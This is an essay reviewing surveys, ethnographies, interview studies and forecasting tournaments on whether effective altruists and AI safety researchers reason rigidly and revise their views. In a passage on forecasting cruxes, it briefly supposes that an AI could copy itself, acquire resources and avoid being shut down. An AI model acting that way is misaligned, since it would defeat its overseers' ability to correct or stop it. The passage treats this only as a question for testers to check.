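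Nobody seems to have published a rate of autism among effective altruists or AI safety researchers. *Neurodivergent EA community survey results 2023* only asked who would be interested in an online group, and just over 40 people were. The nearest useful figures come from a survey of readers of the blog Slate Star Codex. Its post *Assortative Mating And Autism* (2020) reports that about 4% of 8,043 readers had a formal diagnosis, rising to 6% of those under 30 and 8% of those under 20. The post compares this with the roughly 2.5% of American children who had a diagnosis, and concludes that readers were plausibly two to three times as likely to be autistic as Americans in general.

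The readers' sex ratio accounts for part of that gap. Boys receive a diagnosis about four times as often as girls, so a rate of 2.5% for all children means about 4% for boys and 1% for girls. In the 2020 EA Survey, 84% of the people who came from LessWrong or the blog's Reddit forum were men. A group with that mix should have a rate of about 3.5%. Readers under 20 would then have a little over twice that rate, and readers under 30 less than twice.

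Many autistic adults also have no diagnosis, especially those who grew up when doctors seldom looked for autism. In *Aspergers Survey Re-results*, an old LessWrong poll, 28% of 268 respondents scored high on a questionnaire about autistic traits, but only 5% of the first 82 had a diagnosis. People who open a post about Asperger's syndrome may already wonder whether they have it, and a high score isn't a diagnosis. When researchers interviewed 11 Cambridge mathematics students with similar scores, seven met the full diagnostic criteria.

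Autism is therefore probably more common among readers of rationalist blogs than among the public. Some effective altruists read these blogs, but most found the movement in other ways, so their rate of autism could be anywhere between the public's and the blog readers'.

The idea that autistic people reason rigidly about morality has less support, and the evidence for it doesn't match the complaint about EA. In *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, Patil, Melsbach and colleagues (2016) asked autistic adults whether they would personally harm someone to help more people. Overall, they answered much as other adults did, because two tendencies cancelled out. People with stronger autistic traits were less willing to do harm, apparently because they found the situations distressing. People with more alexithymia (difficulty identifying one's own feelings)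 were more willing, apparently because they felt less concern for the victim.

The study did find that autistic participants stuck rigidly to a moral rule against harming people, but critics of EA fear people who would break that rule whenever doing so would help more people. Alexithymia is also unlikely to explain why effective altruists accept instrumental harm more than others do, because Law and colleagues found no clear difference in alexithymia between effective altruists and the public.

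Other studies have found stricter judgements. *Disgust Processing and Potential Relationships with Behaviors in Autism* describes a study in which autistic adults judged other people's transgressions more rigidly and severely, whether or not they were deliberate. *Mental State Understanding and Moral Judgment in Children with Autistic Spectrum Disorder* cites research in which autistic adults thought accidental harm deserved more punishment. But *Integrating intention and context* found no such difference between adults with Asperger's syndrome and other adults, in a sample of about 30. *Moral Foundations Theory Among Autistic and Neurotypical Children* reports that some studies of autistic young people found more emphasis on authority and rules than on abstract principles such as justice. Effective altruists, by contrast, put unusually little weight on authority, and their critics accuse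 them of caring too much about an abstract principle.

Researchers don't agree on whether a consistent style of judgement is a fault. In one earlier experiment, young people compared pairs of children in short stories, such as a nice child who behaved badly and a nasty child who behaved well. Autistic participants consistently judged by behaviour, while others also took character into account. The researchers considered the autistic participants' pattern more rational, though a critic could as easily call it rigid. *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively* (Bastan, Beck and Surtees, 2024) repeated the task with 24 autistic adults and 24 others of similar age, sex and cognitive ability. It found no meaningful difference between the groups in moral comparisons or on an updated Cognitive Reflection Test. They differed only in that the autistic participants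 rated themselves as less intuitive. A study this small can reliably detect only large differences, so smaller ones may exist.

Bastan and colleagues also describe two experiments on how much evidence people want before deciding. Participants saw beads drawn from one of two jars and had to say which jar it was. In one experiment, autistic teenagers asked for more beads than other teenagers. In the other, which matched the groups on cognitive ability, autistic adults asked for fewer beads than other adults and decided after a single bead in half of the trials.

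Even if autistic people did reason more rigidly, this would explain very little about the movement. If 8% of effective altruists were autistic, compared with 3% of some other group, and autistic people were half a standard deviation more rigid on average, the average effective altruist would be 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations more rigid than the average member of the other group. That difference is too small to notice. If the autistic share were 28%, as high as the share with high scores in the LessWrong poll, the difference would still be only 0.125 standard deviations.

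The same assumption would help little in judging an individual. If an autistic person and a non-autistic person were picked at random, the autistic person would be more rigid about 64% of the time, so guessing from the diagnosis would be wrong more than a third of the time. Guessing the diagnosis from someone's manner is even riskier because, as Slate Star Codex points out, many autistic people could be highly analytical even if few highly analytical people are autistic.

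## What have ethnographers and interviewers observed?

Personality scales and reasoning puzzles show how people respond to problems a researcher sets. Ethnographers spend months or years among the people they study, in person or online, and record what they do as well as what they say. Interviewers get less time with each person, but they can ask follow-up questions and let people answer in their own words. The charge that effective altruists are rigid is largely about what they do when a principle conflicts with something else they care about, such as a child or a family dinner, and few surveys have asked about that.

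### What a few interviews can show

A single interview can refute a claim about all effective altruists, such as that none ever puts family ahead of the greater good. Interviews can also uncover the reasons behind an answer. Someone who ticks "consequentialism" on a form but keeps ordinary promises may think that keeping promises usually turns out well, partly doubt the theory, or never have noticed a conflict.

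Interviews are a poor guide to how common anything is. If 15 of 18 interviewees say their values haven't changed, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%, even if the researcher drew them at random from the whole movement. If one member in ten holds some opinion, a random sample of 18 will include nobody who holds it about 15% of the time (0.9¹⁸). In practice, most interview studies, like the EA Survey, rely on convenience samples.

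People also can't always say why they acted. One member proposed commissioning an ethnography of EA, in which an outsider would look for beliefs that would persist because they serve a social function, whether or not they were true. Another member preferred that people explain their donations in public. Others replied that people writing for an audience write about the decisions that are easiest to justify, and might speak more freely to an ethnographer who hid their names.

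### A community with its own culture

The ethnography most directly about AI safety is *Fieldbuilding and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues published in the journal First Monday in 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online community-building (forums and careers advice), AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

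In their introduction, Ahmed and colleagues follow an imaginary computer science student who worries about the ethics of the technology she is learning to build. She joins a student group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and finds forums where people debate how to do the most good. She chooses a career with AI's dangers in mind, takes a job building language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers posted on the same forums. At every step, the same people give her both moral reasons and claims about AI. Ahmed and colleagues call the community's practices mutually reinforcing. For example, forums bring in people who go on to write forecasts and papers, which give newcomers a reason to join.

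*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this account and proposes a code of conduct for the field. It highlights the community's close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and warns of an intellectual monoculture. To counter this, it would require researchers to document and publish their work so that outsiders can challenge it.

Ahmed and colleagues give a convincing account of how someone could absorb a moral outlook and a set of forecasts together. Their study is much weaker evidence that people in AI safety think alike, because they define the community partly by its shared values and looked for it where people with those values gather. An engineer who came to the field through ordinary computer science and never reads the forums would hardly appear. They also study the community as a whole, so they describe how ideas spread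 but not how a particular member settles a moral question.

Ahmed criticizes the field's influence. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she worries that journalists on philanthropist-funded fellowships may be "laundering that ideology" through major newsrooms, and says policymakers should listen to experts on AI's social effects at least as much as to technical experts. Her views help explain why the study focuses more on power and influence than on conscience, though they don't make her observations wrong. When someone posted the paper on LessWrong, the only substantive reply was a complaint that the introduction was hard to read and never stated its main point.

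Journalists have described the same insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, leaving behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths. One reader agreed and added that the field's public appeals rely on abstract calculations about billions of future lives and include few human stories.

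### The same formula with different values

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, found much more disagreement. They compared effective altruists' work on neglected tropical diseases (such as leprosy and dengue fever), cultured meat (grown from animal cells in a bioreactor) and AI safety. Each researcher had already completed a separate study, and they combined these with new interviews.

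| | Tropical diseases | Cultured meat | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews in the original study | 55 | 76 | 46 |
| New interviews | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Period of the original study | 2013–2017 | 2010–2023 | 2016–2021 |
| Original interviewees | scientists, officials, charity workers | scientists, funders, proponents | people in EA, existential risk research and transhumanism |

(Transhumanists want to use technology to fundamentally change the human condition.) A total of 217 interviews is large for this kind of research, but many interviewees were not effective altruists, and the original study of tropical diseases was about the history of health policy. The evidence on how members reason comes from a smaller number of conversations, which the article doesn't count separately.

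Effective altruists commonly rank problems by importance (how large a problem is), tractability (how far extra work would help) and neglectedness (how little other people are doing about it). Taillandier and colleagues argue that these criteria look rigid but leave a great deal of room for members' own preferences, intuitions and moral judgements. For example, the criteria don't determine how much a chicken's suffering counts relative to a human's. Suppose one grant would spare 10,000 chickens a year of suffering, and another would spare 50 people a year of comparable pain. Someone who counts a chicken's suffering as a hundredth of a human's would treat the first grant as equivalent to sparing 100 people, and would fund it. Someone who counts it as a thousandth would treat that grant as equivalent to sparing only 10 people, and would fund the second.

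Several interviewees doubted the numbers. One, who gave mostly to a malaria charity, said the huge expected values in longtermist arguments are "kind of like magic numbers". Another thought effective altruists had gradually come to expect their figures to be less firm than they first seemed. A third described the frustration of paying for a careful trial and finding barely any effect, and thought people had grown tired of that level of rigour. These interviewees hadn't given up on comparing charities, but they don't sound like people who would act on a calculation regardless of its result.

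The interviews on AI safety include a rare description of someone changing their mind for moral reasons. A computer science graduate student had rejected EA's arguments about AI because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, which concerns how to value people who may or may not come to exist. This thinking led him to care more about future people's welfare, and then to reconsider his career.

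A sympathetic reader will see a man who followed an argument to a conclusion he hadn't wanted, but a critic will notice that the quoted passage doesn't say what happened to his technical doubts. He may have resolved them, or they may have stopped mattering because even a small chance that the warnings are right can justify the work if future people count for enough.

A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that he might spend more time on AI safety if he were a better person. But the topic was on the fringe, and if he worked on it, he would lose funding and could support fewer students. He seems to have accepted that the work was morally important but still put his students and his funding first. The researchers don't say whether he considered himself an effective altruist.

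Taillandier and colleagues also trace how Holden Karnofsky changed his mind about funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2011 he declined to recommend a grant, although he agreed with many of the institute's most controversial views, partly because few people well placed to judge its work had endorsed it. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had reversed its position on both the institute and AI safety, after informal discussions with researchers and investors who had raised the alarm. Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise. Taillandier and colleagues attribute the reversal to an investor's intuition, but it could also have been a reasonable response to more people raising the alarm. Karnofsky already thought in 2011 that unfriendly AI was an existential risk, but he later came to trust different people's judgement about it.

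The harshest comments came from people who worked on cultured meat and had to deal with effective altruists as funders or competitors. One scientist complained of "dogmatic thinking" and a lack of humility, but welcomed the money. A start-up founder called the way effective altruists do "moral calculus" immoral, shady and poorly thought out. Another interviewee had lost confidence in the movement because people who weren't experts would justify their spending with a "tiny equation". Their main complaint was that effective altruists were overconfident in a field they didn't know well, which could be true whatever moral theory they held.

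Taillandier and colleagues criticize effective altruism as a form of "philanthrocapitalism", in which rich donors bring business methods to public problems, and they conclude that it helps technology elites remake the world in their own image. They also report that members disagree about whose wellbeing matters most, and that the movement openly acknowledges the disagreement. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told them that the leaders' interest in existential risk might feel "out of touch" to the rest of the community. Because this disagreement complicates their critique, their report of it is more credible than a supporter's would be.

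### One movement for the public and another for insiders?

Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of ‘doing good’*, argues that the movement has always presented itself differently to the public than to its core members. Its books and newspaper articles for the public were about giving to the world's poor, while leaders and highly engaged members talked among themselves about AI, existential risk and the transhumanist future that Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others had imagined in the early 2000s. In her view, phrases such as "doing good" were vague enough to cover both. The poverty work gave the movement credibility and attracted recruits, some of whom then moved on to AI.

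Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, observed the movement online for four years without taking part. She collected more than 12,000 texts and analysed 4,836 of them, about a quarter from three community forums. The rest included web pages, handbooks, talks, grant records and financial statements from over 200 organisations. She also used web archives to recover deleted pages.

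She chose not to interview members, because she expected them to be less candid with her than with each other. EA organisations had published many guides on how to talk about the movement, and the Centre for Effective Altruism advised members to consult it before giving interviews. She asked the Centre to confirm that it had bought Wytham Abbey, a property near Oxford, for about £15 million. It asked why she wanted to know and then stopped replying, so she got the answer from the land registry.

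Her method suits her historical claim because hindsight can't have influenced a text written in 2012. That year, MacAskill wrote approvingly that newcomers often began with global poverty or animal suffering and were later convinced by arguments about existential risk. This is good evidence that concern about AI was not a late addition.

It is harder to show that the ambiguity was strategic. The guides suggest that leaders thought carefully about what to tell different audiences, as most organisations do. But the AI material was public, and Gleiberman herself quotes leaders complaining that people wrongly equated effective altruism with donating to poverty charities. The Centre also published a diagram of a "funnel" on its website, with a large audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom. Members who sincerely wanted different things could have produced the same two sets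 of texts without anyone planning it.

Gleiberman calls the core's agenda an entirely different project from effective giving. But in the EA Survey, highly engaged members would give longtermist causes only somewhat more of the movement's resources than other members would. She prioritized posts by leaders and core members and posts that moderators had recommended, so the core she describes may look more united than highly engaged members are. Her argument bears only indirectly on moral rigidity. If she is right, some people who moved from malaria to AI were following a path recruiters had planned, and their change of mind is weaker evidence of independent thought.

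### How members describe obligation and guilt

Other researchers asked members about their own lives. Dan Artus wrote a dissertation on the movement's London community, based on time he spent with its members. Griffes (2019) shared the dissertation's abstract with other effective altruists in *Radical Consequence and Heretical Knots*, and one of them posted long extracts.

Some of the Londoners do try to keep feeling out of their moral decisions. A woman whom Artus calls Claire said she minimised the role of emotion in hers. She relied on charity evaluators instead of doing the calculations herself, because they had done more research than she ever could. That may be typical, since an employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism once guessed that over 90% of Giving What We Can's members had no distinct model of their own for deciding where to donate.

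Members also drew on emotion. Claire said it was fairly common for them to watch videos of factory farms when they needed motivation. Another member described giving to an ineffective local charity as a guilty pleasure, an "empathic hit" like buying an ice cream.

Artus rejects the complaint that effective altruists don't see the people they help. He writes that nobody could accuse the members he met of not caring, and suggests that their empathy comes after they have worked out where help would achieve the most. But he also writes that the demand on them ends, in principle, only when they can give no more. One volunteer, "Sarah", left because she did not want to be the person she would become in the movement.

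Members had mixed reactions. One couldn't make sense of parts of the first chapter. The member who posted the extracts wasn't sure how much of the London community Artus had captured, but recognised Sarah's story. This member wrote that some people accept the logic but leave because they can't see themselves as the high-earning hero in a story about extreme inequality. Another member thought the main idea was that people who could always do more good keep second-guessing themselves and burn out.

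Many members do set a limit, judging by Jurczyk's interviews in *Value Drift in the Effective Altruism Movement*. For a sociology thesis, Jurczyk interviewed 18 current or former effective altruists, typically for about 50 minutes each. (Jurczyk's later summary gives the number as 17.) The interviewees were unusually committed. For example, 61% had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, compared with 36% of respondents to the 2018 EA Survey.

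Even these people described many exceptions. One would happily give more than 10% of their income, but not at their children's expense, and explained, "I buy the utilitarian ethics piece, and I'm also selfish." Another, despite their views on animals, would always eat the turkey their mother had cooked. A third supported local organisations because it seemed right to pay a fair share. A parent called family "a constraint to the optimization" and said that someone who cared enough would reduce such constraints, but that they themselves were definitely not trying to.

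All four make exceptions to utilitarianism, but they think about their exceptions differently. The parent and the self-described selfish donor accept the theory and admit to falling short of it. The person who gives a fair share seems to believe they owe something to their own community, and the person who eats the turkey said they valued social comfort and community more than EA. A philosopher would distinguish the two who fail to live up to a standard from the two who recognise other standards, but answers to a questionnaire on behaviour would not show this difference.

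Fifteen of the 18 interviewees felt they had not become significantly less aligned with EA's values. Six said they held such beliefs before they heard of EA, including one who would be "doing it on a desert island". This supports the idea that EA attracts people who already think this way. Nine had changed causes or described themselves as open to new and unusual ideas. But one, asked what might make them leave, could think only of disasters such as a severe head injury. Another linked their steadiness to being autistic and disliking change.

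Jurczyk suspects that participants underestimated how much their values might change, and warns that members who mix mainly with each other risk groupthink. One participant admitted that their work was sometimes no longer much about animals and more about social pressure. "Value drift" is the community's own term for moving away from its values, and it biases the study by making leaving sound like a failure. Jurczyk discusses this problem, and two participants told her that such changes are usually fine. David Moss of the EA Survey helped choose the topic and commented on the interview questions. Jurczyk found most participants through EA Facebook groups, so the study includes almost no one who had left, and those people might have described the pressure more harshly.

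The fullest defence of guilt is *The missing mood about EA guilt*, a blog post by a community member, acotra. She works well over 40 hours a week out of a sense of moral obligation, feels guilty when she falls short, and wouldn't want to be someone who didn't. Many rationalists in the Bay Area consider guilt a bad motive because it makes people miserable and less effective. She argues that anyone who wants to talk her out of feeling guilty should have to show that her moral beliefs are false, not just that guilt is bad for productivity. She compares herself to a volunteer soldier, who isn't excused for deserting just because most people never enlist.

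She borrows a distinction from the economist Bryan Caplan, who contrasts a "Catholic" morality, which sets extremely high standards and enforces them loosely, with a "Protestant" one, which sets moderate standards and enforces them strictly. Caplan prefers the Protestant kind, but acotra thinks many effective altruists are naturally inclined toward the Catholic kind. The Catholic description fits several of Jurczyk's interviewees, who accept a standard they don't intend to meet fully, and acotra herself, who admits that she could work more and spend less.

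Her essay doesn't fully fit the picture of effective altruists as calculators. She refuses to give up guilt for the sake of output, because that would mean treating even her conscience as something to optimise, and her morality is stricter as a result. She is also a moral anti-realist, meaning she doesn't think there are moral facts independent of anyone's attitudes. This makes her a counterexample to The New Republic's claim that effective altruists believe in an objectively correct way to live. She has also become more open to the possibility that the hardcore EA view of morality is deeply mistaken.

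One reader replied that guilt had never made them a better person. Another thought the disagreement was mostly about temperament, and that guilt might need to play a different role in EA for each kind of person.

In *Being an EA*, an undergraduate anthropology dissertation from 2022–23, Wiaterek argues that members' altruism resembles sharing, extended across space and time. Sharing seems a gentler motive than calculation or obligation. She also argues that EA can be understood as a "lifestyle movement", in which people pursue change through how they live. She worked from a few cases and makes no claim about the movement as a whole.

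### What people keep to themselves

Jurczyk and Artus did not set out to study people who work on AI. *The Seeker's Game* is much closer to such a study. It draws on a visit to Berkeley in February 2023, when its author formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked more casually with about 30, most of whom had some involvement in AI alignment. The published vignettes describe roughly ten of them under pseudonyms, mostly from Shakespeare.

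"William" rejects the transhumanist future that people around him seem to take for granted, but says little about it, partly because he fears distracting them from more urgent dangers. "Othello" suspects that a friend's work at an AI company could help to end civilisation, but feels too awkward to say so. "Fang" wants to ask whether EA is actually bad, but most of his friends and colleagues belong to it and he fears losing them. Not everyone felt constrained. "Romeo" had spent years among people who didn't seem to care whether humanity survived, and found Berkeley an oasis of sanity.

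These stories need careful handling because the author asked people about opinions they had trouble voicing and about feeling alienated. This helps explain why many of the answers concern silence and alienation. The author also filled some gaps with interpretation and chose stories that seemed either typical or surprising. However, participants could correct their own vignettes and were asked months later whether they still agreed with them. In the first 17 vignettes, which may include some participants more than once, ten people's views were unchanged, three had strengthened, three had weakened, and one person had withdrawn his endorsement. He had described steering discussions in his local group towards conclusions he thought the Centre for Effective Altruism wanted.

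For Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a rationalist writer interviewed ten people connected with fringe groups such as Leverage Research and the Zizians. They included former partners of the writer and the father of a friend of the writer's child. These ties gave the writer unusual access, but may have made harsh criticism harder. The writer considers the wider rationalist community "remarkably functional". The interviews help explain how some groups went wrong, but they don't show how likely a group is to go wrong.

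At the other extreme, *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) describes the first general meeting of the University of Pennsylvania's revived EA club, which a student reporter attended for 34th Street Magazine. In many ways it was like any other student society's meeting, with cheap pizza and a president who struggled with his slides. This is only weak evidence against the accusation that EA is a cult, because any group will try to seem normal at a meeting for newcomers.

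### Did anyone observe moral reasoning?

Ahmed and colleagues emphasise what members share and Taillandier and colleagues emphasise what they dispute, but the two accounts are compatible. Members largely agree on a method of arguing, in which it makes sense to compare very different kinds of good and a thoughtful outsider may question the experts. They disagree about which values to put into the comparison, how far to trust the answer, and how much they personally owe. This could explain why a scientist working on cultured meat finds them dogmatic, although they see themselves as arguing about everything. The scientist objects to the method, which members seldom debate.

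The researchers also disagree about where members are most honest. Gleiberman trusted forum posts over interviews, but the Berkeley vignettes contain doubts that participants had kept from most of their community. One participant, "Adrian", develops his ideas through free association, metaphor and anecdote, but before posting on LessWrong he restructures the text and adds citations and arguments because he expects readers to dismiss it otherwise. Anyone who studied only his posts would think he reasoned more formally than he does. Members may well hide embarrassing facts from outside researchers and unfashionable doubts from each other, in which case neither source is enough alone.

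Interviews with insiders can miss the social reasons for people's decisions. "Richard", another participant in Berkeley, noticed that when he asked people about their life decisions, they gave him arguments and played down their social reasons. If Richard is right, the graduate student who credited population ethics with his change of career may have left out the friends who introduced him to the subject.

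Most of the evidence about individual decisions therefore consists of people explaining themselves afterwards. The best test would be to watch effective altruists while they decide, for example when a committee chooses between grants or a safety team argues about whether to release a model, but none of these researchers reports having done that. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked AI safety experts a standard list of questions about the future of AI, not about how they make moral choices.

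Researchers in AI safety and ethics rarely study people. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) surveyed 93 experts and interviewed 17, and found that this was largely because researchers were unfamiliar with the methods for doing so or thought they didn't fit with their own.

An anthropologist may soon fill part of this gap. The Wenner-Gren Foundation's *Spencer Marc Kaplan* describes a Yale doctoral project, funded since 2024, on how AI researchers in San Francisco reckon with the effects of their technology on society. Kaplan once worked for an AI start-up and planned an internship at Microsoft Research for summer 2026, according to the Foresight Institute's *Spencer Kaplan*. His work could be especially useful because he is studying AI researchers in general rather than effective altruists. If engineers with no interest in moral philosophy also turn ethical questions into optimisation problems,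 the habit may come more from engineering than from EA.

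## Do they revise their views and tolerate disagreement?

People who explain why they changed their minds may misremember or tidy up the story. Asking the same people the same question in two years avoids this problem. Rethink Priorities has tracked political labels this way, but the only published figures on cause priorities seem to be old. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) used encoded email addresses to match 184 people who took the EA Survey in both 2015 and 2017.

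By 2017, 36 of the 184 had moved AI into their top or near-top priorities, and seven had moved it out. If those 43 people had been equally likely to move it either way, a split this uneven would happen less than once in 10,000 times. Seventeen people moved global poverty out of their top or near-top priorities and nine moved it in, a difference that could easily be chance. The change was clearer at the very top of the scale, where 35 people stopped calling poverty the top priority and 11 started.

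Nearly a quarter of the group therefore changed sides on AI within two years, which is evidence that they do revise their views. But most of them moved towards AI as it was gaining support around them. The seven who moved away from it are better evidence of independence, as are the 13 who stopped ranking it first, though some may have answered differently without changing their minds. The 184 also include only people who stayed, so anyone who left because they disagreed about AI is missing.

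### Averages can move when nobody changes their mind

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 members, 600 put poverty first and 400 put AI first. If 150 of the poverty supporters leave and 150 people who already put AI first join, the share putting AI first rises from 40% to 55%, though no member has changed their mind.

Hurford and Barnett faced a version of this problem. In the 2017 survey, people who had discovered EA by 2013 were far less likely than later arrivals to give poverty a high priority, but in the 2015 survey, newcomers were less keen on poverty than veterans. The 2017 gap may therefore reflect a change in who was joining rather than members losing interest in poverty over time.

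In the 2019 survey, 42% of respondents said they had switched causes. When Rethink Charity made respondents choose a single broad area, 84% of those who chose global poverty had never switched, compared with about 45% of those who chose the long-term future. So most people who put the far future first, including most of those likely to support work on AI risk, had once put something else first, though this doesn't show that they would switch again.

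These switches may not have involved any change of values. AI's ratings have kept rising, but according to Ballan, average agreement with the movement's characteristic ideas has hardly changed since 2022, apart from small rises for insect sentience and digital minds. If the spread of longtermism had caused AI's recent gains, agreement with longtermism should have grown too. More probably, people whose values have changed little now find AI more urgent, or different people are answering the survey.

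### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has twice brought together people who worry about AI and people who don't. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 169 people took part. Roughly half were experts on various dangers, and half were "superforecasters", who have a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives to be accurate and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

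Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. In their final estimates, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

They find this puzzling if participants weighed clues impartially, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their opinions, especially on questions that nobody can check for decades. They also give one piece of evidence about the worried side in particular. People who thought the risk from AI was very high made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and they overestimated how worried other participants were. Effective altruists similarly overestimated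 their own community's support for work on AI.

Wishful reasoning could explain this pattern, but it isn't the only possible explanation. Someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it surpasses humans should expect a few fairly ordinary years followed by a few terrible decades. Overestimating other people's worry is harder to explain away, though it is a mistake about people rather than about AI.

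Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was disappointed by the result. He wrote in *The Extinction Tournament* that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill should have produced good shared predictions. He suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, since they had a dozen other questions to discuss.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

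The institute designed its second study partly to test that suspicion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It lasted eight weeks in April and May 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the EA community recommended most of the concerned participants. Some of these participants may not call themselves effective altruists, but no other study of persuasion has a sample as close to the people this charge is about.

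Participants debated on a private forum and met an opponent by video every two weeks. They estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 domain experts | 11 AI safety and other researchers |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
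| Median forecast, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Average forecast, before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Average forecast, after | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Raised their forecast | 5 | 0 |
| Lowered their forecast | 4 | 6 |

(One more sceptic raised a forecast only to correct a typing error.)

The concerned group moved further, though the difference is much smaller in odds than in percentage points. Its median fell by five points, from 25% to 20%, which reduced the odds by a quarter. The sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 points, but this raised their odds by about a fifth. Odds are the fairer measure because someone who starts at 0.1% has almost no room to fall and would need a huge change of view to rise by five points. The sceptics' average, unlike their median, moved slightly away from the concerned group's.

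Few of these changes seem to have come from debating the sceptics. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts mentioned the response of governments and the public to AI, which had grown after the release of GPT-4 that spring. It is reasonable to revise a forecast because governments have started to act. One participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared. Another shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and the sixth gave no reason.

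The study also gave the concerned group fewer chances to be persuaded. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this could be the most important century. They also held three question sessions with AI risk experts, which most sceptics attended. The concerned participants had no comparable programme of sceptical reading and spent less than half as much time on the project.

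Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the deadlock. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two groups produced similar lists. Both knew that sceptics think it is very hard to kill everyone, and that the concerned think nobody knows how to align an AI. However, one reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* noticed that the concerned group's own list began with the claim that survival would require many things to go right, which was missing from the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's case.

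Academics also commonly fail to convert their opponents. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. The scholars rarely abandoned their original theory.

### What would have changed their minds?

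The organisers asked both sides to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. They collected about 250 ideas and asked for forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The forecasts of a typical pair of opponents differed by 22.7 percentage points, and they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points.

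Arithmetic explains some of that. If you put a risk at 0.1%, you can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So very confident people have to expect to stay confident. But the two sides were also waiting for different evidence. Sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and gave little weight to theoretical arguments, while the concerned group was more interested in whether alignment research would succeed.

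The groups agreed on more than their forecasts for 2100 suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of extinction or another very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

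Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. The concerned group also trusted arguments with several logical steps more than the sceptics did.

Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about whether that trust is a fault. One suspected special pleading, unless people concerned about AI risk reason the same way about other subjects. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history has to use theory, because the historical record counts against their prediction. A third answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them. This reader added that people in AI safety have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they may be among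 the most important people in history. The point about motive is serious, but superforecasters also have reputations to protect.

For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds. The institute thinks people would mostly treat a peer's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, but it can't rule out that they would just be conforming.

Hardly any of the dispute was about morality. One sceptic considered a 1% risk high, and another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policies as a 25% chance. Koçak and colleagues found a similar pattern in podcast debates. Because so little of the dispute was moral, the study tested how willing people are to revise their forecasts but not their moral theories.

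A better test would give people evidence of known strength and measure how much they change their views. Bowes (2025), in *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, used this approach for politics in two American studies with 6,181 participants, defining rigidity as updating one's beliefs less in response to evidence. Nobody seems to have run such a test on effective altruists.

### Who has been right so far?

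By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares them with the forecasts. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. On three standard tests of language models and the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it that July.

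The experts therefore did better on AI, but this doesn't prove that the people worried about extinction are right. Across all the resolved questions, which included the price of green hydrogen and carbon capture, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. People's accuracy was also unrelated to how dangerous they thought the next century would be. Skill at predicting hydrogen prices may have little to do with understanding AI, so the lack of a link gives little support to either side.

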